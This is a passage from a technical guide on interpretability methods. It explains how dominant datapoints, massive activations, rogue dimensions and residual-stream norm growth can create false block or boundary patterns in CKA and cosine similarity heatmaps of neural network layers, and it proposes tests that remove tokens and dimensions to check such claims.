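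The input that makes a block's interior bright can also make the region next to it dark, which gives the block a sharp edge. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving one vector far enough away sharply lowers the CKA between the original set and the altered one. In the earlier example of 512 perpendicular vectors, lengthening one from 1 to 100 and leaving the other 511 unchanged gives a CKA of about 0.05 between the layers before and after the change.

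### The images behind the blocks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, projected every test image onto the first component of layers inside a block. Most projections were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The researchers call the images with these large projections dominant datapoints. ResNet-164 has 164 layers, but its heatmap has several hundred rows because it includes every intermediate step. The dominant images were consistent between rows 250 and 500.

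The dominant images in one training run had blue backgrounds, and those in another run of the same architecture had white ones. Their activation vectors had norms much larger than the median and pointed in similar directions. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced an image with a solid block of its background colour, the activations grew even larger. Solid images in one run's colour had little effect on the other run, which explains why blocks from different runs were so dissimilar.

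To test whether these images caused the blocks, the researchers ranked the images by their projection on the first component at row 300, left out the highest-ranked ones, and recomputed the heatmap. Leaving out the top 10 percent eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1 percent was enough.

They repeated the test with other kernels, which are functions for scoring how alike two inputs are within a layer. The linear kernel produced especially strong blocks. A cosine kernel ignores vector length, but it still separated the dominant images from the rest because their vectors point in a direction of their own. A third kernel, based on distance, was also sensitive to the dominant images. Removing these images eliminated the blocks under every kernel tested. Finding a block under several versions of CKA, or after scaling every vector to the same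 length, is therefore weak evidence that the block describes most of the inputs.

### How much the blocks meant

The blocks reflected the networks' real, strong response to certain background colours. But the large blocks of similar layers were absent for the other 90 percent of images, so a reader would have wrongly taken the original heatmap as a description of how the networks handle images in general.

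Other evidence complicates this conclusion. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an image's class and found that accuracy improved little from layer to layer inside the blocks but rose steadily in networks without blocks. They could also delete layers from the middle of a network that had a block without losing much accuracy. Probe and test accuracy count every image equally, so a few dominant images couldn't produce these results on their own. The layers inside a block apparently did little to improve classification, even though they kept changing the representations of ordinary images.

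The 2022 study also found a way to train large networks without blocks. It added a penalty whenever the first component of a layer explained more than 20 percent of the variance:

penalty = α · max(share of variance in first component − 0.2, 0)

where α sets the strength. The blocks disappeared and accuracy didn't suffer. ResNet-164 scored 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.4 percent without it. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points in the four networks tested. A large network can therefore do equally well without the block, although Nguyen and colleagues caution that the penalty may have changed other things too.

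Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce heatmaps chosen in advance. They trained wide ResNets to reproduce the heatmap of a narrow one, which changed accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. They also trained a small network until its heatmap resembled a Christmas tree, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9 to 85.5 percent. These networks are artificial, but they show that networks with very different heatmaps can perform almost equally well.

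Some blocks do predict function. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) studied vision transformers with a matrix of cosine similarities, which give long vectors no extra weight. In the image model DINOv2, replacing a layer with another from the same block preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different block made the model collapse. A replacement model that repeatedly applied just two trained blocks recovered 96 percent of DINOv2's probe accuracy. The layer swaps and the replacement model are the evidence that these blocks matter, because they tested the computation directly.

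### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have dropped the tokens with the largest projections and recomputed a language model's CKA heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues left the question open for language models. There are good reasons to expect a similar result in some models, but the evidence so far is indirect.

In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed CKA heatmaps for three language models, LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The first two layers and the last one differed from the others, and the middle layers formed blocks. They interpreted the blocks as redundancy. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations begin at layer 2 and end at layer 31 of 32, so a block created by a single token with these activations would have edges within about one layer of those in the heatmap. This match is only suggestive,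 because the first and last layers could easily be unusual for other reasons.

Some evidence besides the heatmap also suggests redundancy. After Ding and colleagues merged away 20 percent of LLaMA2-7B and briefly retrained it, it averaged 61.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.8 for the original. As in the image networks, the middle layers may be partly redundant even if a few tokens make them look more alike than they are.

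*OrthoRank* (2025) provides more specific evidence from Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. After the layer where the attention sink appears, the sink token's normalized vector stays almost the same through the remaining layers. Any other token's vectors at two layers are steadily less similar the farther apart the layers are. A heatmap dominated by the sink token would therefore show a solid square, which a researcher would read as a stage, while one based on the other tokens would fade gradually away from the diagonal and look like drift.

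The huge tokens in Llama 2 7B share a direction, and *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same in other language models, across layers as well as tokens. Several such tokens would therefore tend to contribute to the same component, as the dominant images did.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It measured the first component's share of the variance with and without the first token of each text. In GPT-2, leaving out these tokens, which made up at most 1.3 percent of the sample, reduced the share from 96.7 to 3.9 percent. The share fell much less in Pythia-160M, from 92.4 to 88.2 percent, and in Pythia-1.4B, from 95.7 to 91.6 percent. Leaving out other special tokens made no further difference.

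Dropping the first token would therefore be a poor test in the Pythia models, where something else still dominates. The dominant input could be other tokens with massive activations, such as the periods and newlines that Sun and colleagues describe, or a coordinate that varies widely across most tokens. Ranking all the tokens by projection helps distinguish these possibilities.

### A removal test for language models

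The researcher takes the vectors that produced the heatmap from a layer near the middle of the block, subtracts their average, finds the first principal component and plots the absolute projection of every token on it. A small group of tokens far above the rest suggests that a few inputs dominate. If the same tokens stand out at other layers in the block, they could be making those layers look alike. A single broad hump suggests a direction that most tokens share.

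The researcher then drops the tokens with the largest projections, using the same tokens for every layer, and recomputes the heatmap and the boundary. The researcher should try several cutoffs, such as 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 percent, because the right one depends on prompt length. First tokens make up 10 percent of the sample if each prompt has 10 tokens but only 0.2 percent if each has 512. After each removal, the researcher should recompute the first component in case another group of tokens now dominates it.

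The researcher should keep the tokens in the prompt while the model runs and remove only their saved vectors, because deleting the first token from the text would usually just shift the massive activations to the next token.

For comparison, the researcher drops the same number of tokens at random, perhaps 100 times, and records how the heatmap and boundary change. This shows whether the result depends only on having fewer tokens. The comparison is lenient, because dropping the largest projections always weakens the first component. Even if the projections follow a bell curve with no outliers, dropping the top 10 percent lowers the variance along that component by about 38 percent, and dropping the top 1 percent lowers it by about 8 percent. A block that disappears at the 1 percent cutoff is therefore much better evidence of a few dominant tokens than one that only weakens at 10 percent.

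| After dropping the top tokens | After dropping random tokens | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Block disappears at a small cutoff | Block stays | A few tokens create the block |
| Block fades slowly as the cutoff rises | Block stays | Many tokens share the direction |
| Block and boundary stay | Block and boundary stay | A few tokens are not the cause |
| Block disappears | Block disappears | The sample is too small to support a block |

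If the block disappears but a weaker edge remains at the same layer, the ordinary tokens may change there too, and the researcher can base the claim on that edge. If the block stays, a large coordinate shared by most tokens could still be causing it.

The rows of the matrix can represent vocabulary items or whole prompts instead of tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies CKA to directions that stand for vocabulary items, and uses the bright blocks, along with four other diagnostics, to choose a range of layers. To check those blocks, a researcher would rank and drop vocabulary items. If each row is the average of a whole prompt, dropping a row removes the entire prompt, so the researcher would have to leave out the first token before averaging.

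Comparing training runs revealed the problem in the ResNets, but it is less informative for language models because a block created by the first token could look the same across seeds.

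## Checking for rogue dimensions and anisotropy

If a boundary remains after a researcher drops the most extreme tokens, it may still come from a rogue dimension, a coordinate whose large mean or variance across most tokens dominates cosine and distance measures. One such coordinate among thousands can make a layer look very different from the one before it. It can also make almost any two tokens look alike, so a layer may seem highly anisotropic because of a few coordinates.

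### Large at most tokens or at a few

Unlike massive activations, rogue dimensions are large at most tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, turned this difference into a test. They ranked the absolute values of all the coordinates in a layer over 50,000 passages and counted the top 1 percent as extreme. A coordinate is an outlier dimension if its median is extreme, meaning it has an extreme value in at least half of the passages. This rule doesn't find outlier dimensions in every layer. If all the coordinates varied over the same range, no median would come near the top 1 percent.

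In the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the test found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. A standard criterion for massive activations found none in those layers.

A rogue dimension can also separate a few kinds of token from the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate at each layer of four models. The values often formed two groups, one of them made up of tokens in the first position or full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity was above 0.99 between first-position tokens, but it was still 0.623 between tokens from other positions. Dropping the first token would therefore leave much of the anisotropy in place.

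### Splitting cosine similarity by dimension

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The i-th term is the contribution of dimension i. Suppose three tokens have the vectors A = (10, 1, 2), B = (10, 2, 1) and C = (10, 2, −1). Each vector has length √105, so the contributions are easy to compute.

| Pair | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Cosine | Cosine without dimension 1 |
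|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.952 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.990 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.952 | 0.019 | −0.019 | 0.952 | 0.00 |

Both pairs look nearly identical because of dimension 1. Without it, A and B are still similar, but A and C are not similar at all. Removing a coordinate also shortens the vectors, so the last column is not the sum of the contributions from dimensions 2 and 3.

The mean cosine, one of the two measures of anisotropy, averages these terms over many random pairs of tokens. If researchers draw the two tokens independently, the average of each term is

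average contribution of dimension i = (average of uᵢ / ‖u‖)²

since the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. A coordinate therefore raises the mean cosine only if its average, after scaling each vector to length 1, is far from zero.

This means that the mean cosine can miss a rogue dimension. Suppose a coordinate is +100 at half the tokens and −100 at the other half, and every other coordinate is small. It contributes nothing to the mean cosine, yet it makes the cosine of almost every pair close to 1 or −1. Measured by the share of the largest singular value, the same layer would be extremely anisotropic. (A single huge token can also raise that share.)

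The averaging formula doesn't apply to a layer-by-layer similarity matrix, because the matrix compares the same token's vectors at two layers, and those vectors are not independent. If the coordinate with values of ±100 kept its sign from one layer to the next, it would contribute nearly all of the similarity. A researcher should therefore split the cosines in the matrix itself into each coordinate's contribution.

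### One dimension in the late layers

Timkey and van Schijndel applied the split to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran the models on 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia in sequences of 128 tokens, then sampled 500,000 random token pairs. At each layer they calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the pairs' mean cosine similarity.

They also tested which coordinates determine whether one pair looks more similar than another. They removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and correlated the new values with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

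| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest dimension | r² after removing that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5 percent | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3 percent | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4 percent | 0.046 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6 percent | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 66.6 percent | 0.591 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3 percent | 0.566 |
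| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6 percent | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3 percent | 0.028 |

In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed at least 99 percent of the mean cosine similarity. In the final layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Together, those 767 would form a vector with a length of only about 21.

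Removing one coordinate may not be enough. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates contributed about 27 percent each. Removing one left r² at 0.967, but removing three lowered it to 0.352.

Some of the published r² values need checking. In all four models, the columns for removing three and five coordinates are identical at every layer. For RoBERTa and XLNet, the appendix also gives the same values for cosine similarity as for Euclidean distance, so one set may be a copying error. BERT's values differ between the two tables, which makes its figure of 0.046 more reliable than XLNet's 0.028.

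XLNet also has an apparent boundary at exactly mid-depth. The table splits its mean cosine into two parts, using the published shares.

| XLNet layer | Mean cosine | From the largest dimension | From the other 767 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.070 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.124 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.514 | 0.467 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.563 | 0.530 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 0.811 | 0.015 |

Between layers 5 and 6, the mean cosine nearly triples, but the entire increase comes from one coordinate. A researcher who saw only the total would probably report a boundary there. The last column shrinks partly because the growing coordinate lengthens the vectors, so it doesn't show what the other coordinates would do alone. Removing the largest contributors is a better test. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top five, the mean cosine never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, and the curves became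 much flatter.

Among these models, only GPT-2 has the pre-norm design of current language models. The others end each layer with LayerNorm, whose learned scales and shifts can enlarge a coordinate directly. The percentages may therefore not hold for newer models, although the split can be applied to any set of vectors.

### Word meaning in the last layers

Rogue dimensions can also make information seem to disappear. Earlier studies had found that cosine similarities in the final layers of these models hardly matched human judgments of word similarity. Some researchers had concluded that the last layers lose general word meaning and specialize in the training task, which would put a stage boundary late in the model.

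Timkey and van Schijndel retested this with four sets of human ratings covering 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the cosines with the ratings. They then standardized the vectors and repeated the comparison.

Standardization improved the match with human ratings in every model, except in BERT's early layers. The later layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better, so most of their apparent decline came from how cosine similarity weights the coordinates rather than from lost information. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help much in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still varied enough to dominate the cosines.

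This result undermines cosine-similarity evidence for a late boundary. It matters less for the four-stage hypothesis, because a linear probe can give a rogue dimension a small weight, and that hypothesis uses one to measure the decline in word-meaning information.

### Two dimensions in Pythia 12B

The two outlier dimensions at layer 4 of Pythia 12B are a clear case of a boundary that a few coordinates create in a similarity matrix, since only smooth drift remained when Belrose and colleagues removed them. Each entry in their matrix compares the covariance matrices of two layers, A and B, which record how the coordinates vary together across tokens:

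similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by the sizes of the matrices keeps the general growth of the vectors from affecting the score.

Two coordinates can outweigh more than 5,000 others. Suppose all 5,120 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and at one layer the variance of two of them jumps to 1,000. The similarity between the layers before and after the jump is then 0.07, although the other 5,118 coordinates haven't changed. Any two later layers have a similarity of at least 0.997, even if the other coordinates vary in completely different ways, provided their part of the matrix stays the same size. The heatmap would have a dark edge at the jump and a bright square after it.

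Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens from each layer on the other layers and recorded how much its predictions worsened. The predictions worsened more where the covariance similarity was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78. But the outlier dimensions affected the lenses as well as the covariance matrix, so the agreement between them is weak evidence for a change at layer 4 beyond those dimensions.

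It isn't clear whether these coordinates are rogue dimensions in the strict sense. Covariance doesn't depend on a coordinate's mean, so both must vary strongly between tokens, but a few massive activations could produce that variation. For example, a value of 3,000 at one token in every 2,048 would produce a variance of about 4,400 even if the coordinate were zero everywhere else. Removing the coordinates eliminates the false boundary in either case. Their median absolute values would distinguish rogue dimensions from occasional massive activations.

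### Does the model use its rogue dimensions?

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether rogue dimensions affect a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers, then measured how the predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT.

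By contrast, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that disabling outlier dimensions in every layer severely damaged models. Disabling two raised BERT-base's loss from 2.30 to 4.53 and RoBERTa's from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random dimensions left the losses at 2.31 and 2.00. XLNet's loss rose from 5.2 to 8.4. In GPT-2 large, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 300.

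Much of the disagreement is probably due to the number of layers in which each study disabled coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers only in the last layer, the model still worked well, and the damage grew as they included earlier layers. The studies also chose coordinates differently, since Kovaleva and colleagues looked for unusually large LayerNorm parameters at the same coordinate in many layers, while Timkey and van Schijndel used contributions to cosine similarity.

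Several studies connect outlier dimensions with word frequency. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled two dimensions in BERT-base after training it on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and accuracy fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. The size of a token's values in these dimensions correlated with how common the token was in the training data.

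To test whether frequency was the cause, Puccetti and colleagues trained smaller BERT models on altered text. In the ordinary model, disabling the most important outlier lowered MNLI accuracy by 12.7 percentage points. In a model whose training text had many common words replaced by rare ones, the largest drop was 2.4 points. That model was less accurate to begin with, and they caution that this may account for part of the difference.

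They also found that a single coordinate's importance can peak partway through a model. In BERT-base, disabling dimension 381 did the most harm in layers 4 to 6 of 12, where its magnitude correlated most strongly with token frequency.

Macocco and colleagues found a different connection with token frequency in newer decoder-only models. Setting the last layer's outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia 12B and from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outliers acted like a constant bias toward common tokens such as "the", and the other coordinates outweighed this bias when the context called for a different token.

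The effect isn't universal. Removing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma 9B. Without their outliers, most of the newer models predicted common tokens less often, whereas BERT predicted them more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different architectures and selection rules may explain this difference.

A direction that all tokens share can have a function too, even if it isn't a single coordinate. Tuomi removed the average direction from the stream entering layer 10 of Phi-2. Strong activity in that layer's feed-forward units increased about ninefold, and the next-token prediction changed by a KL divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.022 for a removal along a random direction. The average direction appears to keep most of these units below their firing threshold.

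A boundary claim doesn't depend on settling this dispute. A coordinate can be essential to the model and still jump at one layer while thousands of others change smoothly. The jump is then evidence about what that coordinate does, but it doesn't show that the layer begins a new stage. In six of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues studied, the last layer had many more outlier dimensions than earlier layers. A late boundary in those models may partly reflect the adjustment toward common tokens, a real but narrow function.

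### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

One explanation for anisotropy is that the model repeatedly lowers the scores of rare tokens during training, which pushes their vectors in a shared direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. All of these models were substantially anisotropic in at least one layer, as were most of the speech and image transformers they tested. The speech models had a mean cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer.

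They then studied a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings. Its output vectors had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than its input vectors. When they added the same random vector to every input, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. As attention sharpened over checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and key vectors, which determine where attention goes, gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions. Godey and colleagues conclude that training favours sharp attention and that anisotropy follows from it.

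Machina and Mercer reached the opposite conclusion in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), citing large Pythia models whose representations are close to isotropic. Godey and colleagues also found exceptions in their own experiments, where the image transformer MiT was nearly isotropic and ViT had a low mean cosine similarity in every layer. The evidence fits the weaker claim that transformers tend toward anisotropy but training can avoid or remove it.

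The answer may also depend on the measure. Two dimensions dominate Pythia 12B's covariance, but the mean cosine could still be near zero if the values in those dimensions averaged to about zero. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that some conclusions depend on unreliable measures and that perfectly isotropic vectors may be incompatible with well-separated clusters. Anisotropy is therefore not necessarily a defect to remove.

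For stage claims, the main lesson of the untrained block is that a gradual rise in mean cosine can come from the architecture alone.

### A dimension-removal test

The test starts with the saved vectors that produced the boundary. At each layer, the researcher applies the median rule to find coordinates that are large on most tokens. The researcher also repeats the other measurements with and without the tokens that have massive activations, to see how much of each coordinate's effect comes from those tokens.

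Next, the researcher splits the cosine by dimension and plots the five largest contributions at each layer, along with the sum of the rest. The plot should show the contributions themselves as well as their shares of the total. In XLNet's embedding layer, the largest coordinate supplied 30 percent of the mean cosine, but the total was only 0.037, so its contribution was a negligible 0.011.

The researcher should rank coordinates by a criterion that suits the tool. For cosine similarity, the criterion is each coordinate's contribution to the similarity. For CKA, covariance similarity or Euclidean distance, ranking by variance is better, because these measures ignore a constant value shared by all tokens.

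The researcher then removes the top coordinate, the top two, and so on up to five, and locates the boundary again after each removal. The list of coordinates to remove should combine the leading ones from both sides of the boundary and stay the same at every layer, because removing different coordinates before and after the boundary could create a boundary where there was none.

As in the test that drops tokens, the researcher also removes random sets of five coordinates. This comparison is lenient too, since losing five ordinary coordinates out of several thousand rarely matters. Removing the coordinates ranked sixth to tenth is a stricter comparison. If that weakens the boundary nearly as much as removing the top five, the change extends beyond a few exceptional coordinates.

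| After removing the top one to five | After removing random coordinates | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary disappears, leaving smooth drift | Boundary stays | A few coordinates create the boundary |
| Boundary weakens but stays at the same layer | Boundary stays | Other coordinates also change there |
| Boundary moves to another layer | Boundary stays | The original location depended on a few coordinates |
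| Boundary hardly changes | Boundary stays | Individual coordinates are not the cause |

The last result doesn't rule out a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, but it can spread one rogue dimension over thousands of coordinates so that none has a large share. If the mean cosine is high and no coordinate stands out, the researcher should subtract the average vector and repeat the measurement. If one direction still dominates the variance, they should remove the first few principal components instead of single coordinates.

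Training checkpoints may help separate rogue dimensions from massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found that last-layer outlier dimensions became common in Pythia 12B around steps 3,000 to 4,000. In two smaller Pythia models, the long BOS vector appeared earlier, at about step 1,000. If the same order holds within one model, a boundary already present at step 2,000 probably doesn't depend on the last-layer outliers, though it could still depend on massive activations.

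## Checking for growth in the residual stream's norm

A boundary that remains after extreme tokens and coordinates are removed can still come from norm growth, the tendency of ordinary residual vectors to get longer with depth. An update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less, so neighbouring layers look increasingly similar even if each one does as much processing as the one before.

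### Why a running sum gets longer

When a layer adds an update u to a stream vector h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 h · u

An update perpendicular to the stream makes the last term zero, so the stream gets longer. The stream gets shorter only if the update points against it strongly enough for the last term to outweigh ‖u‖². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that this is unlikely to happen layer after layer in a space with so many dimensions. Each block takes the stream as its input, so updates often point partly along the stream, which makes it grow faster.

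A pre-norm block can't easily compensate for growth in the residual stream's norm, because normalization removes the stream's length from its input. Deeper layers could learn to write larger updates, but that takes larger weights, which standard training penalizes through weight decay.

### Constant updates and exponential growth

Suppose every layer adds an update of length 1, and all the updates are perpendicular to one another. After l updates the stream has length √l. The vectors at layers l and l + 1 share their first l updates, so their dot product is l, and

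cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = l / (√l · √(l + 1)) = √(l / (l + 1))

| Layer | Stream length | Next update as a share of stream length | Angle it turns the stream | Cosine with the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100 percent | 45° | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 45 percent | 24° | 0.91 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 32 percent | 18° | 0.95 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 22 percent | 13° | 0.98 |

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* classifies a reasoning layer as idle when its cosine with the next layer is above 0.95. In this example, the cosine passes 0.95 at layer 10 and stays above it, so that rule would classify every later layer as idle, even though all the layers do equal work by construction.

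The average cosine also rises with the number of layers, from 0.84 in a 6-layer model to 0.94 in a 24-layer one. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found that neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. Accumulation could explain at least part of that, since larger models usually have more layers.

If growth is exponential instead, with perpendicular updates lengthening the stream by the same factor g at every layer, each update is the same fraction of the current length and the cosine is 1/g throughout. The stream may become many times longer without producing a boundary in the cosine curve. A boundary would appear only where the growth rate changes.

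### Growth in real models

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in total. If each update were perpendicular to the stream, the cosine between the stream before and after each of these layers would be 0.957. They also found that uncorrelated updates of the measured size would produce too little growth, so the updates must point partly along the stream, and the real cosine should be somewhat higher.

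Part of the growth comes from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of standard size to the feed-forward blocks, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 still grew at the same rate as in the running model. They guess that a model can't easily erase old information from the stream but can outweigh it by writing new information at a larger scale. The pattern doesn't hold in every model. The norm grows faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small and shrinks in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

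*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model (2026)* reports that the mean norm in a 46-layer Gemma model is about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last layer. The norm therefore grows by roughly 11, 10 and 6 percent per layer over the three stretches. The paper compares how emotions are arranged at layer 31 and at other layers, and attributes a late dip in similarity to a jump in norm between layers 42 and 43. But the dip begins at layer 41, before the jump, and scaling all the vectors equally can't change a cosine. A large update between layers 42 and 43 may still have rearranged the emotions.

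The OPT models depart further from the simple example. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) found that in OPT-175B the cosine between neighbouring layers is about 0.99 from the second layer onward. With updates of equal length, the cosine would not reach 0.99 until about layer 50. The stream was much longer than the updates and nearly orthogonal to them, so a cosine of 0.99 implies an update about 14 percent as long as the stream. The first layer's update is larger relative to the stream and turns it much more, so a similarity matrix would have an edge just after that layer.

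Updates may also change direction relative to the stream. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that in most models tested, updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers, then become smaller relative to it and increasingly aligned with it. An aligned update lengthens the stream but hardly turns it, which further raises the cosines in late layers. Phi-1 was the main exception, and its alignment trend was apparently reversed.

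### Similarity and linearity from the skip connection

The skip connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged, can also make a layer look almost linear. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well the best linear map predicts one layer's vectors, Y, from the previous layer's, X:

linearity = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

They first centred X and Y and scaled each to a total squared length of 1, so the score is the share of Y's variance that a linear map can predict. The score was close to 0.99 in the decoder models they tested.

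A layer can score that high even if its update isn't linear. Suppose the update is perpendicular to the stream and one tenth as long. Copying the input forward then accounts for 1/1.01, or 99 percent, of the output's squared length, even if no linear map can predict any of the update. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted each layer's input from its output, linearity fell considerably. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) also found nonlinearity when measuring feed-forward blocks alone. A linear fit left 61 percent of the variation in one Llama block's output unexplained, and over 70 percent in GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks.

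Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty that pushed neighbouring layers to be more similar. With the penalty, a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and its layers became less linear. If similar layers did little, the penalty should have made the models worse. Many of the individual scores were close to chance, so the gain is modest evidence against treating high cosine as a sign of inactivity.

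Weakening the skip connection directly is difficult because models need it to train. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, trained a 12-layer model on Shakespeare and multiplied the stream by a constant before each addition. With a constant of 0.75, the average CKA between neighbouring layers was 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 with an ordinary skip connection. With 0.25, it fell to 0.52, but the model learned little beyond how common each character is.

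### Do later layers really do less?

If a late update hardly changes the residual stream's direction, the late layers may really have less effect, and the similarity curve would be right. Figliolia and Millidge accept that the effect is weaker but attribute this to the architecture. They built a network that stores each vector's direction and length separately and scales every update to the current length, and compared it with standard networks of 18 to 40 layers, all with 900 million parameters.

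Total turning grew more and more slowly as the researchers added layers to the standard networks, but grew about in proportion to depth in the modified ones. The modified networks also had lower training loss at every depth, and the improvement was largest in the deepest networks. Later layers could apparently do useful work when growth in the norm didn't dilute their updates, which makes it less likely that the standard networks had finished their processing by some depth. However, the new design also adds learned gates, so controlling the norm may not explain all of the improvement in loss.

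The objection misses the main point about a stage claim. A gradual fall in how far each layer turns the residual stream is a change in amount, which doesn't indicate a change in the kind of work the layers do.

### Which readings growth can change

Growth in the stream's norm affects measurements that compare an update with the stream, such as the cosine similarity between adjacent layers and the update's share of the stream's norm. Gahtan and colleagues report that this share averaged 0.54 in a 12-layer Pythia model and 0.18 in a 64-layer Qwen3.5 model. Growth also affects measurements that depend on the absolute norm, including distances between tokens and the accuracy of regularized probes on raw vectors.

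Uniform lengthening changes neither the logit lens nor CKA, so a boundary in either one needs some other explanation.

However, real layers lengthen the stream by adding new vectors to it, and CKA does respond to the addition. Gahtan and colleagues show that if the updates are uncorrelated between layers and vary across inputs in the same pattern, then for an earlier layer i and a later layer j,

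CKA = i / j

The corresponding cosine in the equal-update example is √(i/j). Layers 16 and 32 are therefore as similar as layers 1 and 2, and the bright region around the heatmap's diagonal widens with depth. A researcher might mistake this pattern for a short early stage followed by a long late one. Cosine and CKA would both show the pattern, but their agreement adds no evidence because one is the square of the other in this example. Jiang and colleagues found that the two also track each other closely in a trained image transformer, and attributed this to skip connections, which leave little rotation between layers.

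Accumulation can't explain every three-part pattern. *Beyond Adjacent Layers (2026)* reports that early and late layers resemble each other in thirteen models, and attributes this to growing variance in pre-norm networks. But i/j is smallest for the first and last layers, so simple accumulation predicts that they should resemble each other least. Massive activations are another possible explanation for the resemblance, because they are usually absent at both ends of a model.

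CKA gives longer vectors more weight, so uneven growth across tokens affects it. Figliolia and Millidge grouped tokens whose vectors point in similar directions and measured how much their lengths varied. Within a group, the 10th percentile of length was 0.72 to 0.81 times the group's average, and the 90th was 1.21 to 1.30 times. At the extremes of those ranges, a token at the 90th percentile has more than three times the squared length of one at the 10th, although the two point in nearly the same direction. If these differences widen suddenly at one layer, CKA may show an edge there even if no token has changed direction.

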